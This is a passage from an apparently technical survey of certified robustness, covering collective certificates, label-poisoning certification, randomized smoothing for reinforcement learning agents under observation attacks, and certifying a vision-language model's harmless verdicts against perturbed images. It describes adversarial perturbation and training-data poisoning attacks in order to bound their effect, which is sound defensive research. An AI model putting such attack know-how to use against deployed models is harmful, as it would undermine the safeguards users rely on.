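A separate certificate allows for every new node linking to the same target, which easily closes the gap. When the number of new nodes was 5% of the graph's size, separate certificates covered 0.0% of the Citeseer nodes, while the collective certificate covered 81.2% and took less than a minute to solve. Lai and colleagues also use a linear relaxation, so the true share may be higher.

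The same reasoning applies to poisoned training data, where one altered training set has to cause all the errors. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses a mixed-integer program to count the test nodes that keep their predicted labels when an attacker changes some of the training labels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) does this for attacks on the few examples that adapt a model to a new task. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats each word fragment in a generated sentence as a prediction and bounds how many of them a limited amount of poisoned data can change. Its predictions come from a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data.

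For images, Massena and colleagues get a collective certificate without assuming any locality in the input. Their networks limit how far the class scores for all pixels together can move when the input changes. Changing one pixel's label uses up part of that movement and leaves less for changing others, even those that depend on the same region. The squared radii of the changed pixels add up, so the worst attack is easy to find by sorting the pixels and changing those with the smallest radii first. If 500,000 pixels each had a radius of only 0.001, changing a tenth of them would still take a perturbation of length 0.22.

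On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this certified 77% of labels as correct for an input radius of 0.17. The much slower SegCertify certified 85% with 120 noisy copies. Massena and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same network on photographs of pets, where SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to do better. Their bound is also loose, because it allows changes in the scores that no input could produce. The gap between the certificate and the strongest attacks grew with the input radius. On endoscopy images, the certificate could not rule out that the network would miss 61% of the polyp pixels at an input radius of 0.1, or 87% at 0.3.

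## Fix each action of a reinforcement learning policy

Unlike a segmentation model, which labels all the pixels of an image at once, a reinforcement learning agent makes its predictions one after another, and each one affects what it observes next. At every step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in a video game. The agent receives an observation of that state, such as the image on the screen, and its policy turns the observation into an action. The action leads to a new state and may earn a reward.

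Many agents use a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

At each step, the attacker can add a perturbation of length up to ε to the agent's observation, but can't change the environment itself. The perturbation doesn't move the ball, but it may make the agent move the paddle the wrong way.

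### The case for certifying actions

If an attack changes none of the agent's actions, it can't change the outcome. The first action is the same as without the attack, so the next state is the same too, and so on to the end of the episode. In a partly random environment, the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same.

As with median smoothing, an agent can compute this kind of certificate while it runs, even if an attacker has already altered the observation it uses. Developers may also be able to use the radius at each step to find where the policy is fragile.

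Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, derived certificates for single actions and then used them to bound the total reward.

### A radius from the top two Q-values

Their smoothed policy runs the Q-network on noisy copies of the observation, averages the Q-values for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the two highest averages, and suppose that every Q-value lies between V_min and V_max. The action stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

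(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))].

This is the classifier's formula with rescaled Q-values in place of class probabilities, and it follows from the bound for a mean by the same argument.

Suppose the top two averages are 8 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.42σ. If the averages are instead 53 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the gap is still 3, but the radius is only 0.04σ.

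Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from 10,000 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error at 95% confidence, they lower the highest average and raise the second highest by 1.2% of the range each. This reduces the radius to 0.38σ in the first example and 0.007σ in the second. If the top two averages differ by less than 2.4% of the range, there is no certificate. The agent can't abstain, because a game or a drive requires an action at every step, so it takes the action with the highest estimated average even without a certificate.

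If an attack within the radius brings the top two averages close together, sampling error can make the agent take the wrong action, whereas a classifier would usually abstain.

### Estimating the range of Q-values

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows the range of a Q-network's outputs in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it by running the agent for some episodes and recording the lowest and highest Q-values, V_min and V_max. A later observation could produce a value outside this range, so they clip the outputs to it.

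The clipped network's outputs have known bounds, so the certificate is valid for the policy that averages clipped values, even if the range is poorly estimated. A poor estimate can still lead to worse actions. If V_max is 10, Q-values of 14 and 11 both become 10, which erases the difference between the two actions.

The radius depends heavily on the range of the Q-values, as *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) points out. In its example, the averages are 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and there are 100 noisy copies. The radius is 0.007 for a range of −10 to 10, and 0.086 for a range of −3.5 to 3.5. The paper also objects that the radius may be far too large if the true range is wider than the estimate. Clipping prevents this, as long as the running agent clips its Q-values too.

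Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the share of noisy copies on which each action has the highest Q-value. The classifier's certificate then applies to these shares. If the Q-values stay close to 8 and 5 on every copy, the first action's share is 100%, and only the number of copies limits the radius.

However, a vote doesn't account for how much better one action is than another. Suppose braking always has a Q-value of 5, while swerving has a Q-value of 6 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest. Swerving wins the vote, although its average Q-value is only 3.6.

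### Searching the actions an attacker could force

Certificates for single actions rarely cover a whole episode. If each step independently had a 99% chance of a large enough radius, only 0.7% of 500-step episodes would have one at every step. A single changed action may also take the agent to a state that was not in the original episode, where the certificates already computed don't apply.

Wu and colleagues therefore search every sequence of actions the attacker could make the agent take. At each state, they compute a radius for every alternative action by replacing Q₂ with that action's average. The attacker can force an action only if its radius is at most ε. The search follows each possible action to the next state and repeats the calculation until the episode ends. The certified bound is the lowest total reward on any path.

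Suppose ε is 0.05 and a three-step episode earns a reward of 10 without an attack. The radii at the three steps are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.08, so the attacker can change only the second action. Changing it leads to a new state where the radius is 0.02, so the attacker can also change the third action. If the two new paths earn 7 and 4, the certified reward is 4.

The algorithm then raises ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible, so one run gives bounds for many attack sizes. If rewards are never negative, it can drop a path once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. The bound also covers an attacker who reacts to events, because the search includes every action the attacker could force at every state.

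The search needs a deterministic environment that can return to earlier states, which usually means a simulator. Its bound holds for only one starting state. The number of paths to search can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions at each of 200 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ paths. In the experiments, the search took between a few hours and five days.

The risk of sampling error accumulates across states too. Wu and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.05 at each state the attacker can affect, so their guaranteed confidence for N such states is 0.95ᴺ, or about 0.00004 for 200 states. Their threat model allows a perturbation at every step, although they argue that N is usually small because attackers can perturb only a few steps. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.05 among a million states would fix this and raise the allowance for sampling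 error only from 1.2% to 2.9% of the range.

### Treating the whole episode as one input

Wu and colleagues' other reward bounds need no search. To derive them, Wu and colleagues treat the noise added over the whole episode as one long input and the total reward as one output. If the attacker perturbs each of H observations by at most ε, the combined perturbation has length at most ε√H.

The first bound is for the mean reward. If the total reward lies between J_min and J_max, an attack can lower its mean by at most

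√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ.

For 500 steps and ε = 0.01σ, this is 18% of the range. At about ε = 0.056σ it reaches the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues consider the bound too loose for practical use.

The second bound applies the percentile lemma to the total reward. The median reward under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) percentile of the reward without an attack. For H = 500 steps and ε = 0.1σ, this is the 1.3rd percentile. With 10,000 noisy episodes, the bound is roughly the 108th lowest reward after allowing for sampling error. The largest ε that 10,000 episodes can certify is about 0.15σ per step, while the certificate for a single action can reach 2.25σ.

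These bounds also apply to a policy that acts on one noisy copy per step, which makes it fast. The search instead certifies a policy that averages over 10,000 copies before every action, which took 2 to 9 seconds per step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the mean and percentile bounds do not hold against an adaptive adversary, a problem that *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses.

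### Results in four environments

Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods, though not all in every environment. The environments included Pong, a table-tennis game; Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road; CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart; and Highway, a driving simulation.

Methods designed to resist attacks were generally the most robust. SA-MDP, which has PGD and CVX versions, trains the network to keep its preferred action under perturbation. RadialRL minimises a worst-case training loss. CARRL picks the action with the best worst-case Q-value, but works only for small inputs.

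| Environment | Steps for action certificates | Steps for the search | Largest action radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 500 | 200 | RadialRL for σ up to 1.0 |
| Pong | 500 | 200 | SA-MDP (CVX) |
| CartPole | 200 | 10 | CARRL at higher noise levels |
| Highway | 30 | 10 | CARRL at low noise levels |

On Freeway, RadialRL had a radius of about 1.6 at σ = 1.0. Both versions of SA-MDP had radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0, with no loss of reward in the absence of an attack. On a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels, a perturbation of length 1.6 can change every value by slightly more than 1/255 of its range. Agents with standard training had small radii at every noise level. On Pong, agents tolerated far less noise, and a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most methods.

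The certified rewards were modest. Over 200 steps of Freeway with ε = 1.2, RadialRL's certified reward was 2 points at σ = 0.75 and 1 point at σ = 1.0. On Pong, the bound was above zero only for small attacks and low noise levels. The searches on CartPole and Highway covered only 10 steps, while the action certificates used episodes of 200 and 30 steps, respectively.

Wu and colleagues tested how tight the bounds were by attacking the agents with projected gradient descent, which improved each perturbation in ten small steps. The search's bound equalled the reward under attack for a wide range of attack sizes. The percentile bound was looser, and the mean bound much looser still. On Highway, there was a clear gap between the search's bound and the reward under attack for RadialRL and CARRL at high noise levels.

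That gap may partly reflect a weak attack. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary projected gradient descent works poorly against smoothed agents because it ignores the smoothing noise. On Freeway, it reduced their own agent's score only from 34 to 32, but adding noise while computing the attack reduced the score to 6.6. Where the reward under attack already equals the certified bound, a stronger attack can't reduce it further, except with the bound's failure probability.

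### A small radius may be harmless

In Pong, the radius was small when the ball had just been launched towards the opponent, and rose quickly as the ball came back. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent has no critical action to take while the ball is moving away.

The radius is small when the top two Q-values are close, which is also when choosing the wrong action should lose the least reward, if the estimates are accurate. This weakens the claim that certificates show where a policy is fragile, because the share of uncertified steps can overstate the danger. The reward search corrects for this, since a forced action that loses no reward does not lower the bound, but each such action still adds a branch to explore.

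### The certificate belongs to the smoothed policy

Smoothing can also make an agent much worse at its task. Sun and colleagues compared agents on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, with the reward of an ordinary agent set to 1. Without an attack, smoothing reduced the ordinary agent's reward to 0.42 and the rewards of three robustly trained agents from 0.87–0.95 to 0.25–0.35. Placing a trained denoiser before the Q-network raised the reward to 0.93–0.99. Part of the original drop may come from the noise level. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 for their own agents on Pong, well above the range Wu and colleagues recommend. If they also used it for the earlier agents, the comparison put those agents at a disadvantage.

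A developer may certify the smoothed policy but deploy the original one. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, did this with four simulated robots that had to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid. All four used the same policy, and each saw only the squares around it. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested, so Ahmed deployed the unsmoothed policies and used the certified radius only to compare training methods.

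The table gives the radius for the smoothed policy and the success rates for the unsmoothed one. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals, and the last column gives the worst result among 21 types and strengths of attack or sensor noise. Radius training rewards a large certified radius. In the second and third rows, it used recorded episodes and took place after the main training.

| Training | Mean certified radius | Success without attack | Worst success |
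|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, then radius training | 0.183 | 59.2% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial, then radius training | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial, with radius training during play | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The policy with the largest mean radius, 0.207, had the lowest success rates. With Ahmed's settings no radius can exceed about 0.22, so this policy must have chosen the same action on almost every noisy copy. A policy that always waited would have an even larger mean radius, but no robot would reach its goal.

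The certificate also covered much smaller perturbations than the attacks used. Its radius was 0.141, while changing each of the 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2 gives a perturbation of length 1.7. The good results in the last row are therefore experimental evidence about the attacks Ahmed tried, and the certificate adds no guarantee for the robots as deployed.

Robust training also lowers the reward a policy earns without an attack, by an amount that varies with the task. The loss was 5% to 14% in Sun and colleagues' Atari comparison, and 32% to 72% for four simulated robots in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the Q-network to enlarge the radius at each step, and report up to twice the certified average reward of earlier methods.

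### Continuous actions

A robot's action may be a list of forces to apply at its joints. As with other numerical outputs, nobody can certify that the forces stay exactly the same, so Sun and colleagues use median smoothing to get an interval for each one.

Unlike certificates for discrete actions, these intervals can't be chained together. A slightly different first action leaves the robot in a slightly different state, so the interval computed for the original second state no longer applies. A search can't try every action either, because there are infinitely many. For the total reward, Sun and colleagues therefore use the percentile bound for whole episodes instead.

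They also used median smoothing while training two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. Adding it to ordinary training raised the normalised reward under the worst of four attacks from 0.13 to 0.23, and adding it to an existing robust method raised the reward from 0.27 to 0.60.

### Several agents

The simplest way to certify a team of agents is to treat their joint action as a single class. If each of four agents independently takes its usual action on 95% of noisy copies, all four do so on only 81%, and the certified radius is 0.89σ for the combined perturbation of all four observations. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead certifies each agent separately, which in this example allows each agent's observation to change by up to 1.64σ. If the radii differ, the smallest one applies to the whole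 team.

More agents also mean more chances of a wrong certificate. The Bonferroni correction would solve this for a single step, but Mu and colleagues consider such corrections too strict. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates instead of the chance of getting any wrong. They also multiply each agent's p-value by the agent's importance, measured by how much the team's Q-value depends on that agent's action.

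This makes it easier for unimportant agents to pass, even with little evidence that their actions are stable. The standard guarantee for weighted p-values requires weights that are fixed in advance and suitably scaled, and these weights are neither. The team's radius also excludes agents that fail the test, so an attack within that radius may still change their actions.

For the team's reward, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible actions, as Wu and colleagues do. If an agent's action is uncertain, they try its two most frequent actions and compute a radius within which these two together keep more than half of the votes. This doesn't quite prove that one of the two wins, because a third action with 48% of the votes would beat two with 26% each. Requiring the two to keep more than two-thirds of the votes would be enough.

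The experiments used teams of two and four agents in the games Checkers and Switch, trained with two standard algorithms, VDN and QMIX. Most of the certified radii were between 0.01 and 0.04. On Checkers, the reward bound equalled the reward under attack in every setting. On Switch, the QMIX team's bound also equalled its reward under attack, but both were −20, which is too low for the guarantee to be useful.

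## Limit the loss of total reward against an adaptive attacker

An agent can take different actions under attack and still succeed at its task. In Pong, for example, only the last few moves before the ball arrives decide the point. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total reward directly and allows individual actions to change.

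They also change the limit on the attacker. Action certificates usually allow the same perturbation at every step, but a clever attacker would save up for the moments that matter. Kumar, Levine and Feizi limit only the total over the episode. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the perturbations at each step, the attacker must keep

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where B is the total budget. The attacker may spend all of it on one observation or spread it over hundreds.

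The smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result. It uses one noisy copy per step, so it runs about as fast as the original policy. Averaging happens only during certification, over many complete episodes. If the agent looks at several recent frames, each frame keeps the noise and any perturbation it received when it first appeared, and the attacker can't change earlier frames.

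### Why the usual proof fails when the attacker reacts

The event bound compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the original input and the other on the perturbed input. Treating a whole episode as one long input, as Wu and colleagues do, therefore works only if the attacker fixes every perturbation in advance.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi give an example with two steps and fixed true observations. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation. The second perturbation then varies with the first noise value, so the distribution of noisy observations changes shape instead of only shifting.

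For example, suppose both true observations are 0. The agent moves right if its noisy observation is positive and left if it is negative, and it wins if it moves the same way twice. Without an attack, it wins half the time. An attacker with a total budget of σ who fixes both perturbations in advance can reduce the win rate to 36% by pushing the two observations in opposite directions. An attacker who waits for the first move can reduce it to 16% by pushing the second observation by σ in the opposite direction to that move.

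For p = 0.5 and a perturbation of length σ, the event bound is also 0.16. The ordinary proof doesn't cover the second attacker, but Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that the formula always holds.

### The proof in steps

Take any event that is true or false of a whole episode, such as a total reward of at least 100, and let p be its probability without an attack. The theorem states that under any attacker with total budget B, adaptive or not, the event still has probability at least

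Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof simplifies the attacker until only a fixed shift is left.

1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** At any point in an episode, one of the attacker's options gives the event its lowest probability. Always taking that option does at least as much damage as choosing at random. It is therefore enough to consider attackers whose next perturbation is a fixed function of the episode so far.

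2. **Find the worst event for a given attacker.** The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this event consists of the episodes whose likelihood rises least under the attack. Once the noisy observations are known, the agent and environment behave the same with or without an attacker, so their probabilities cancel out of the comparison. If ηₜ is the noise plus the perturbation at step t, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is Σ (2ηₜ·δₜ − ‖δₜ‖²)/(2σ²).

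3. **Use up the budget.** An attacker with some budget left can spend it at the last step without raising the probability of the worst event.

4. **Move the budget to the start.** Consider the last two perturbations, and fix everything that happens before the attacker chooses the first of them. The attacker must choose it before seeing that step's noise, so its length is settled, and so is the length left for the final step. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only these lengths matter. We can replace the two perturbations with a single earlier one of the same combined length, and the corresponding worst event keeps its probability both with and without the attack. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first coordinate of the first observation.

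5. **Apply the ordinary event bound.** The attacker that remains makes one fixed shift of length B and reacts to nothing.

The central result is the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, which reduces every deterministic attacker to the one in step 5. The lemma pairs this attacker with the game in which it does the most harm, and no other pairing of game and attacker gives a lower probability. The same attack isn't necessarily the best one in other games. In Pong, for example, using the whole perturbation on the first observation would usually achieve little.

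The theorem allows a partly random environment, an agent that sees only part of the state, and a policy that depends on the whole history. But it requires the attacker to commit to each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. The guarantee would no longer apply if the attacker could predict the agent's random numbers, because they could then tailor each perturbation to the noise.

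### What the bound guarantees

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes under noise alone. If the attacker's total budget equals σ, the agent still succeeds in at least Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645) ≈ 74% of episodes. The guarantee is 87% for half that budget and 36% for twice that budget.

The percentage describes a long run of episodes, so we can't use it to predict whether the agent will succeed in the current one. A 26% failure rate may also be far too high for a car. On the other hand, certification needs only complete episodes and their scores. It also works with random environments and continuous actions, which don't suit Wu and colleagues' search over action sequences.

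Kumar, Levine and Feizi use a one-step game to show that the bound is tight. The agent earns the reward if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, set so that this happens with probability p. An attacker who raises that number by B reduces the probability to exactly the bound, so no stronger bound follows from p, B and σ alone. A real game with hundreds of steps may be much more robust than this one, but proving it would require some knowledge of how the game works.

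### From probabilities to average reward

If rewards are never negative, the average total reward is the area under the curve that plots the probability that the total reaches each threshold. Lowering every point on the curve by the event bound makes the new area a certified lower bound on the average under attack. Kumar and colleagues developed this method for a model's confidence scores, and here complete episodes replace the noisy images.

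Suppose an episode earns 0, 100 or 200 points. The agent earns at least 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.8, so its average reward is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.8 = 175. With B = σ, the two probabilities remain at least about 0.74 and 0.44, and the average remains at least about 118. The simpler bound, which uses only the mean and the range of possible rewards, gives about 112.

The curve has to be estimated from sampled episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard allowance for sampling error is 1.4 percentage points at every threshold. For Cartpole, where the agent earns one point per step, Kumar, Levine and Feizi instead estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, and divided the allowed 0.05 probability of error among the steps. This gave slightly better certificates.

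### Long episodes

If an attacker can change each of H observations by at most ε, the total budget is B = ε√H. With a total budget of σ, the attacker can change each observation by up to 0.1σ in an episode of 100 steps, 0.03σ in one of 1,000 steps and 0.01σ in one of 10,000.

These are small changes for a video game. On a greyscale screen of 84 by 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a total budget of 0.1 over 100 steps allows a perturbation of 0.01 per frame, enough to change six of the 7,056 pixels by one grey level out of 255. An attacker who changed every pixel by one level in every frame would need a total budget of 3.3. To keep the same guarantee, the noise level would have to rise from 0.1 to 3.3, several times the difference between black and white.

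### Results in four games

Kumar, Levine and Feizi trained agents on noisy observations and used 10,000 episodes to certify their average reward with 95% confidence. The last column gives the approximate time to play those episodes on one graphics card.

| Game | New observation at each step | Length | Total reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | Up to 200 steps | Steps survived | 22–33 minutes |
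| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 image | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, otherwise 0 | 63–77 minutes |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 image | 250 steps | Game score | 3.8 hours |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | 1.9–2.5 hours |

In Mountain Car, the agent's action is an acceleration, which can be any value in a range. The Atari games, Pong and Freeway, are normally deterministic, so an agent could win by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Such an agent would be perfectly robust to perturbations, so the experiments used versions that make the agent's actions partly random.

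Kumar, Levine and Feizi also designed an attack that saves its budget. In the games with a fixed set of actions, it perturbs an observation only if it can force an action whose Q-value is well below the best, and it stops as soon as the agent's choice changes. They tried several thresholds for "well below" and kept the most damaging. For Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified average reward, which covers every possible attack, was higher than the average that undefended agents earned under this one. Kumar, Levine and Feizi do not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

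In Cartpole, the result depends partly on the choice of undefended agent. The main version used the last five observations (20 numbers), although the four numbers in the latest observation describe the state completely. An undefended agent that used only those four numbers was much harder to attack. The smoothed agents' certified reward still exceeded this agent's reward under attack, but only for large perturbations.

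The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This may be partly because the attack was weak. It chose each perturbation by averaging over 128 noisy copies, but the agent acts on only one copy, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on the copy the agent draws.

The method failed on a full match of Pong, which continues until one player scores 21 goals. The certified reward was no longer higher than the reward the undefended agent earned under attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi explain that the bound allows for a game in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, but each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before. If the rounds were independent, an attacker who spread a budget of 3σ evenly over 30 of them would have only 0.55σ for each, and an agent that normally wins 95% of rounds would still win at least 86%.

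Sampling error adds to the problem because the certificate must allow for 1.4% of matches ending in the lowest possible score, even if no sampled match does. With a budget of 3σ, an attacker could in principle raise that share to 79%.

### Earlier bounds for whole episodes

Wu and colleagues proved their mean and percentile bounds for perturbations fixed in advance, but the bounds also hold against adaptive attackers. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as limited to attackers who don't adapt, which is a fair description of the proofs but not of the bounds.

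For the percentile bound, the event is that the total reward is at or below a threshold. Wu and colleagues' policy for these bounds also acts on one noisy copy per step, and an attacker limited to ε at each of H steps stays within a total budget of ε√H. The adaptive theorem therefore gives the same percentile bound.

The theorem also improves the bound for the mean reward. An attacker with total budget B can lower the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. Applying this to the probability that the total reward exceeds each threshold shows that the mean can fall by at most the same fraction of the reward's range. For 500 steps and ε = 0.01σ, the limit is 9% of the range, half of what Wu and colleagues' formula gives.

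### Certification by optimisation

An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. *ReCePS* represents this change by giving each episode a weight, then finds the weights that produce the lowest average reward. A divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, limits how uneven the weights can be. The resulting problem is convex and has only two unknowns, so a computer can solve it quickly. Mu and colleagues choose their values using 1,000 episodes, then compute the bound from 10,000 fresh ones with a failure probability of 0.01.

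They report higher certified rewards than policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway, especially on Freeway and for larger budgets. The advantage shrank as the noise level rose. Computing the bound for one budget on Cartpole took 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing. On Freeway, both methods took about 0.03 seconds. The difference in computing time hardly matters in practice, because playing the episodes takes far longer.

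If the distribution of total rewards is known exactly, no valid method can improve on the earlier bound using that distribution alone, although Mu and colleagues also argue that their bound is better in theory. Any valid certificate has to cover a game in which the reward depends only on the first number in the first noisy observation and falls as that number rises. In this game, raising the number by B brings the probability at every threshold down to its lower bound at the same time, so the average reward equals the certified one.

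The reported gains must therefore come from the treatment of sampling error or from a mistake in the comparison. Mu and colleagues tuned a parameter of the divergence to get the best certificate. If they did this on the same 10,000 episodes, the true failure probability could be higher than 0.01.

*ReCePS* also covers attackers limited by the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. This adds little, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length of the changes, so a policy smoothing certificate for budget B already covers any attacker whose absolute changes sum to at most B.

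A new certificate covers attacks on the actions themselves, where the attacker can change a limited number of the agent's actions. As a defense, the smoothed policy sometimes takes a different action at random. Suppose there are two actions and the agent switches to the other one 10% of the time. Changing one action can make any particular episode at most nine times as likely, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the agent fails in 1% of episodes without an attack, it fails in at most 9% after one change and at most 81% after two. On Cartpole, more frequent random actions made the policy more robust.

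### Training for a better certificate

The certified reward also depends on how well the policy plays under noise. CAMP, the training method of Wang and colleagues, leaves the certificate unchanged and aims to improve the policy. The budget at which the certified reward stays above a target is hard to maximise in training, because it usually comes from a numerical search over thousands of episodes, which gives no direct way to adjust the network's weights.

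Wang and colleagues instead try to enlarge the radius of each action by adding a penalty when the gap between the top two Q-values is too small. On its own, the penalty makes the network overestimate Q-values and destabilises training. They therefore train a second network without the penalty and train the first to imitate its choices. They apply the penalty only where both networks rank the two actions in the same order.

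CAMP's largest gain was on Cartpole with five observations and σ = 0.4, where it doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, or 0.5σ to 2.5σ. It did clearly better on a driving simulation at every noise level, and its gains on three Atari games were smaller. The baseline in all these comparisons is Wang and colleagues' own version of ordinary noise training, whose results differ from those of Kumar, Levine and Feizi. Wang and colleagues suggest that different software and a different scale for pixel values may explain the difference.

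CAMP roughly doubled the training time in most games, from 7.0 to 13.8 hours on the driving simulation and from 12.7 to 27.9 hours on one-round Pong.

Why the method works is less clear. The penalty may widen the gap between the top two Q-values in typical states, so that noise changes fewer of the agent's actions and its average reward under noise goes up. Wang and colleagues instead point to the smallest gap over 10,000 Cartpole games, which was zero for ordinary training and usually above zero for CAMP. That explanation seems less likely, because the largest minimum they report is 0.0002, far too small to protect an action.

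### Rewards for cautious users

A certified average can hide disasters. A policy that always earns 10 points and one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same average, but many users would prefer the first. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that takes this into account:

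(1/β) · ln(mean of e^(βR)),

where R is the total reward and β is negative for a cautious user. The score is close to the average reward when β is near zero, and a more negative β gives more weight to bad episodes. With β = −0.1, the first policy scores 10 and the second 5.7.

The certificate adapts the optimisation in *ReCePS*. It assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, on the grounds that this affects everything afterwards. That argument is weak because a later perturbation may do more harm, but the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma does justify the assumption for Euclidean length. Li and colleagues also intend their method for measures that penalise one large change more heavily than many small ones. Under those measures, an attack of the same size has a greater Euclidean length when it is spread over several steps, so the assumption fails. Their experiments avoid this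 problem by using only Euclidean length and the sum of absolute changes.

The experiments varied how cautious the agent was during training, separately from the β used for the certificate. In the game Lunar Lander, certified scores improved as the training value went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Cautious training usually raised the certified average reward too, so it may help even users who care only about the average.

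A simulated maintenance task, in which a machine gradually wears out, suggests why. Repairing the machine costs 2 if the agent acts in time and 5 if it waits until the machine is almost worn out. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when its reading of the wear is slightly wrong. An agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

Li and colleagues found the clearest benefits at large budgets, where the certificates are hardest to trust. On Lunar Lander, the noise level σ was 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20σ. Even if 10,000 sampled episodes all succeeded, they would not rule out an attack with a budget of 5σ that made 94% of episodes fail. At larger budgets, a strict certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible score, however cautiously the agent was trained.

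## Fix a yes-or-no judgement of what a generative model produces

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token affects everything that follows, as a reinforcement learning agent's actions do. Certifying that every token stays the same is therefore as hard as certifying every action in a long episode. The alternative is to certify a judgement of the finished answer, such as whether it is harmless.

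### Why not certify the text itself?

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* points out that a certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens haven't changed. If an attack changes the third token, for example, the model chooses the tenth from different probabilities, and the tenth token's certificate no longer applies. The paper deals with poisoned training data and its method adds no noise, but the argument applies to any attack.

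A certificate for the whole text avoids this problem but is very hard to obtain. Even if each of 100 tokens had a 99% chance of staying the same under noise when all the earlier tokens had stayed the same, the full text would stay the same on only about 37% of noisy copies.

Identical text is also often the wrong goal. The paper compares two pieces of cleaning advice. One begins with "You" and recommends bleach with water, and the other begins with "To" and recommends bleach with ammonia, a dangerous mixture. A certificate for identical text counts the different opening word as a failure, although only the ammonia matters. The paper calls the absence of any change "stability" and the absence of harmful changes "validity". Stability is still the better goal for some texts, such as a laboratory instruction in which changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 may ruin the experiment.

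### From a verdict to a certificate

Seferis and colleagues certify vision-language models, which reply in text to an image and a written prompt. They add Gaussian noise to the image, leave the prompt unchanged, and pass each reply to a judge, usually another language model, which assigns it to a category. The model and the judge together form a classifier, so the ordinary certificate applies. If the judge classifies at least a share p of the replies as harmless, with p above one half, the majority category stays "harmless" for every perturbation of the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

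The certificate still holds if the model generates its words partly at random, as most language models do. Each noisy image then has some probability of producing a harmless reply, and the bound for a mean applies to the average of these probabilities.

The categories can take three forms:

- **Harmful or harmless.** The smoothed model returns only the verdict, not a reply. The main use is to show that a model which refuses a harmful request will go on refusing it, whatever an attacker does to the image within the radius.
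- **Robot commands.** If a robot has a fixed list of commands, such as "open gripper" or "turn left slowly", each command is a class. The judge only has to correct typing errors.
- **Answers with the same meaning.** The judge compares each new reply with the earlier ones. If it matches one, that answer gets another vote, and otherwise it starts a new category. The smoothed model returns the answer with the most votes.

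The third form needs a small correction, because the event bound requires an event fixed in advance and here the categories depend on which replies come first. Choosing the answer from one batch of noisy copies and counting matches in a fresh batch would solve this.

### When the judge is wrong

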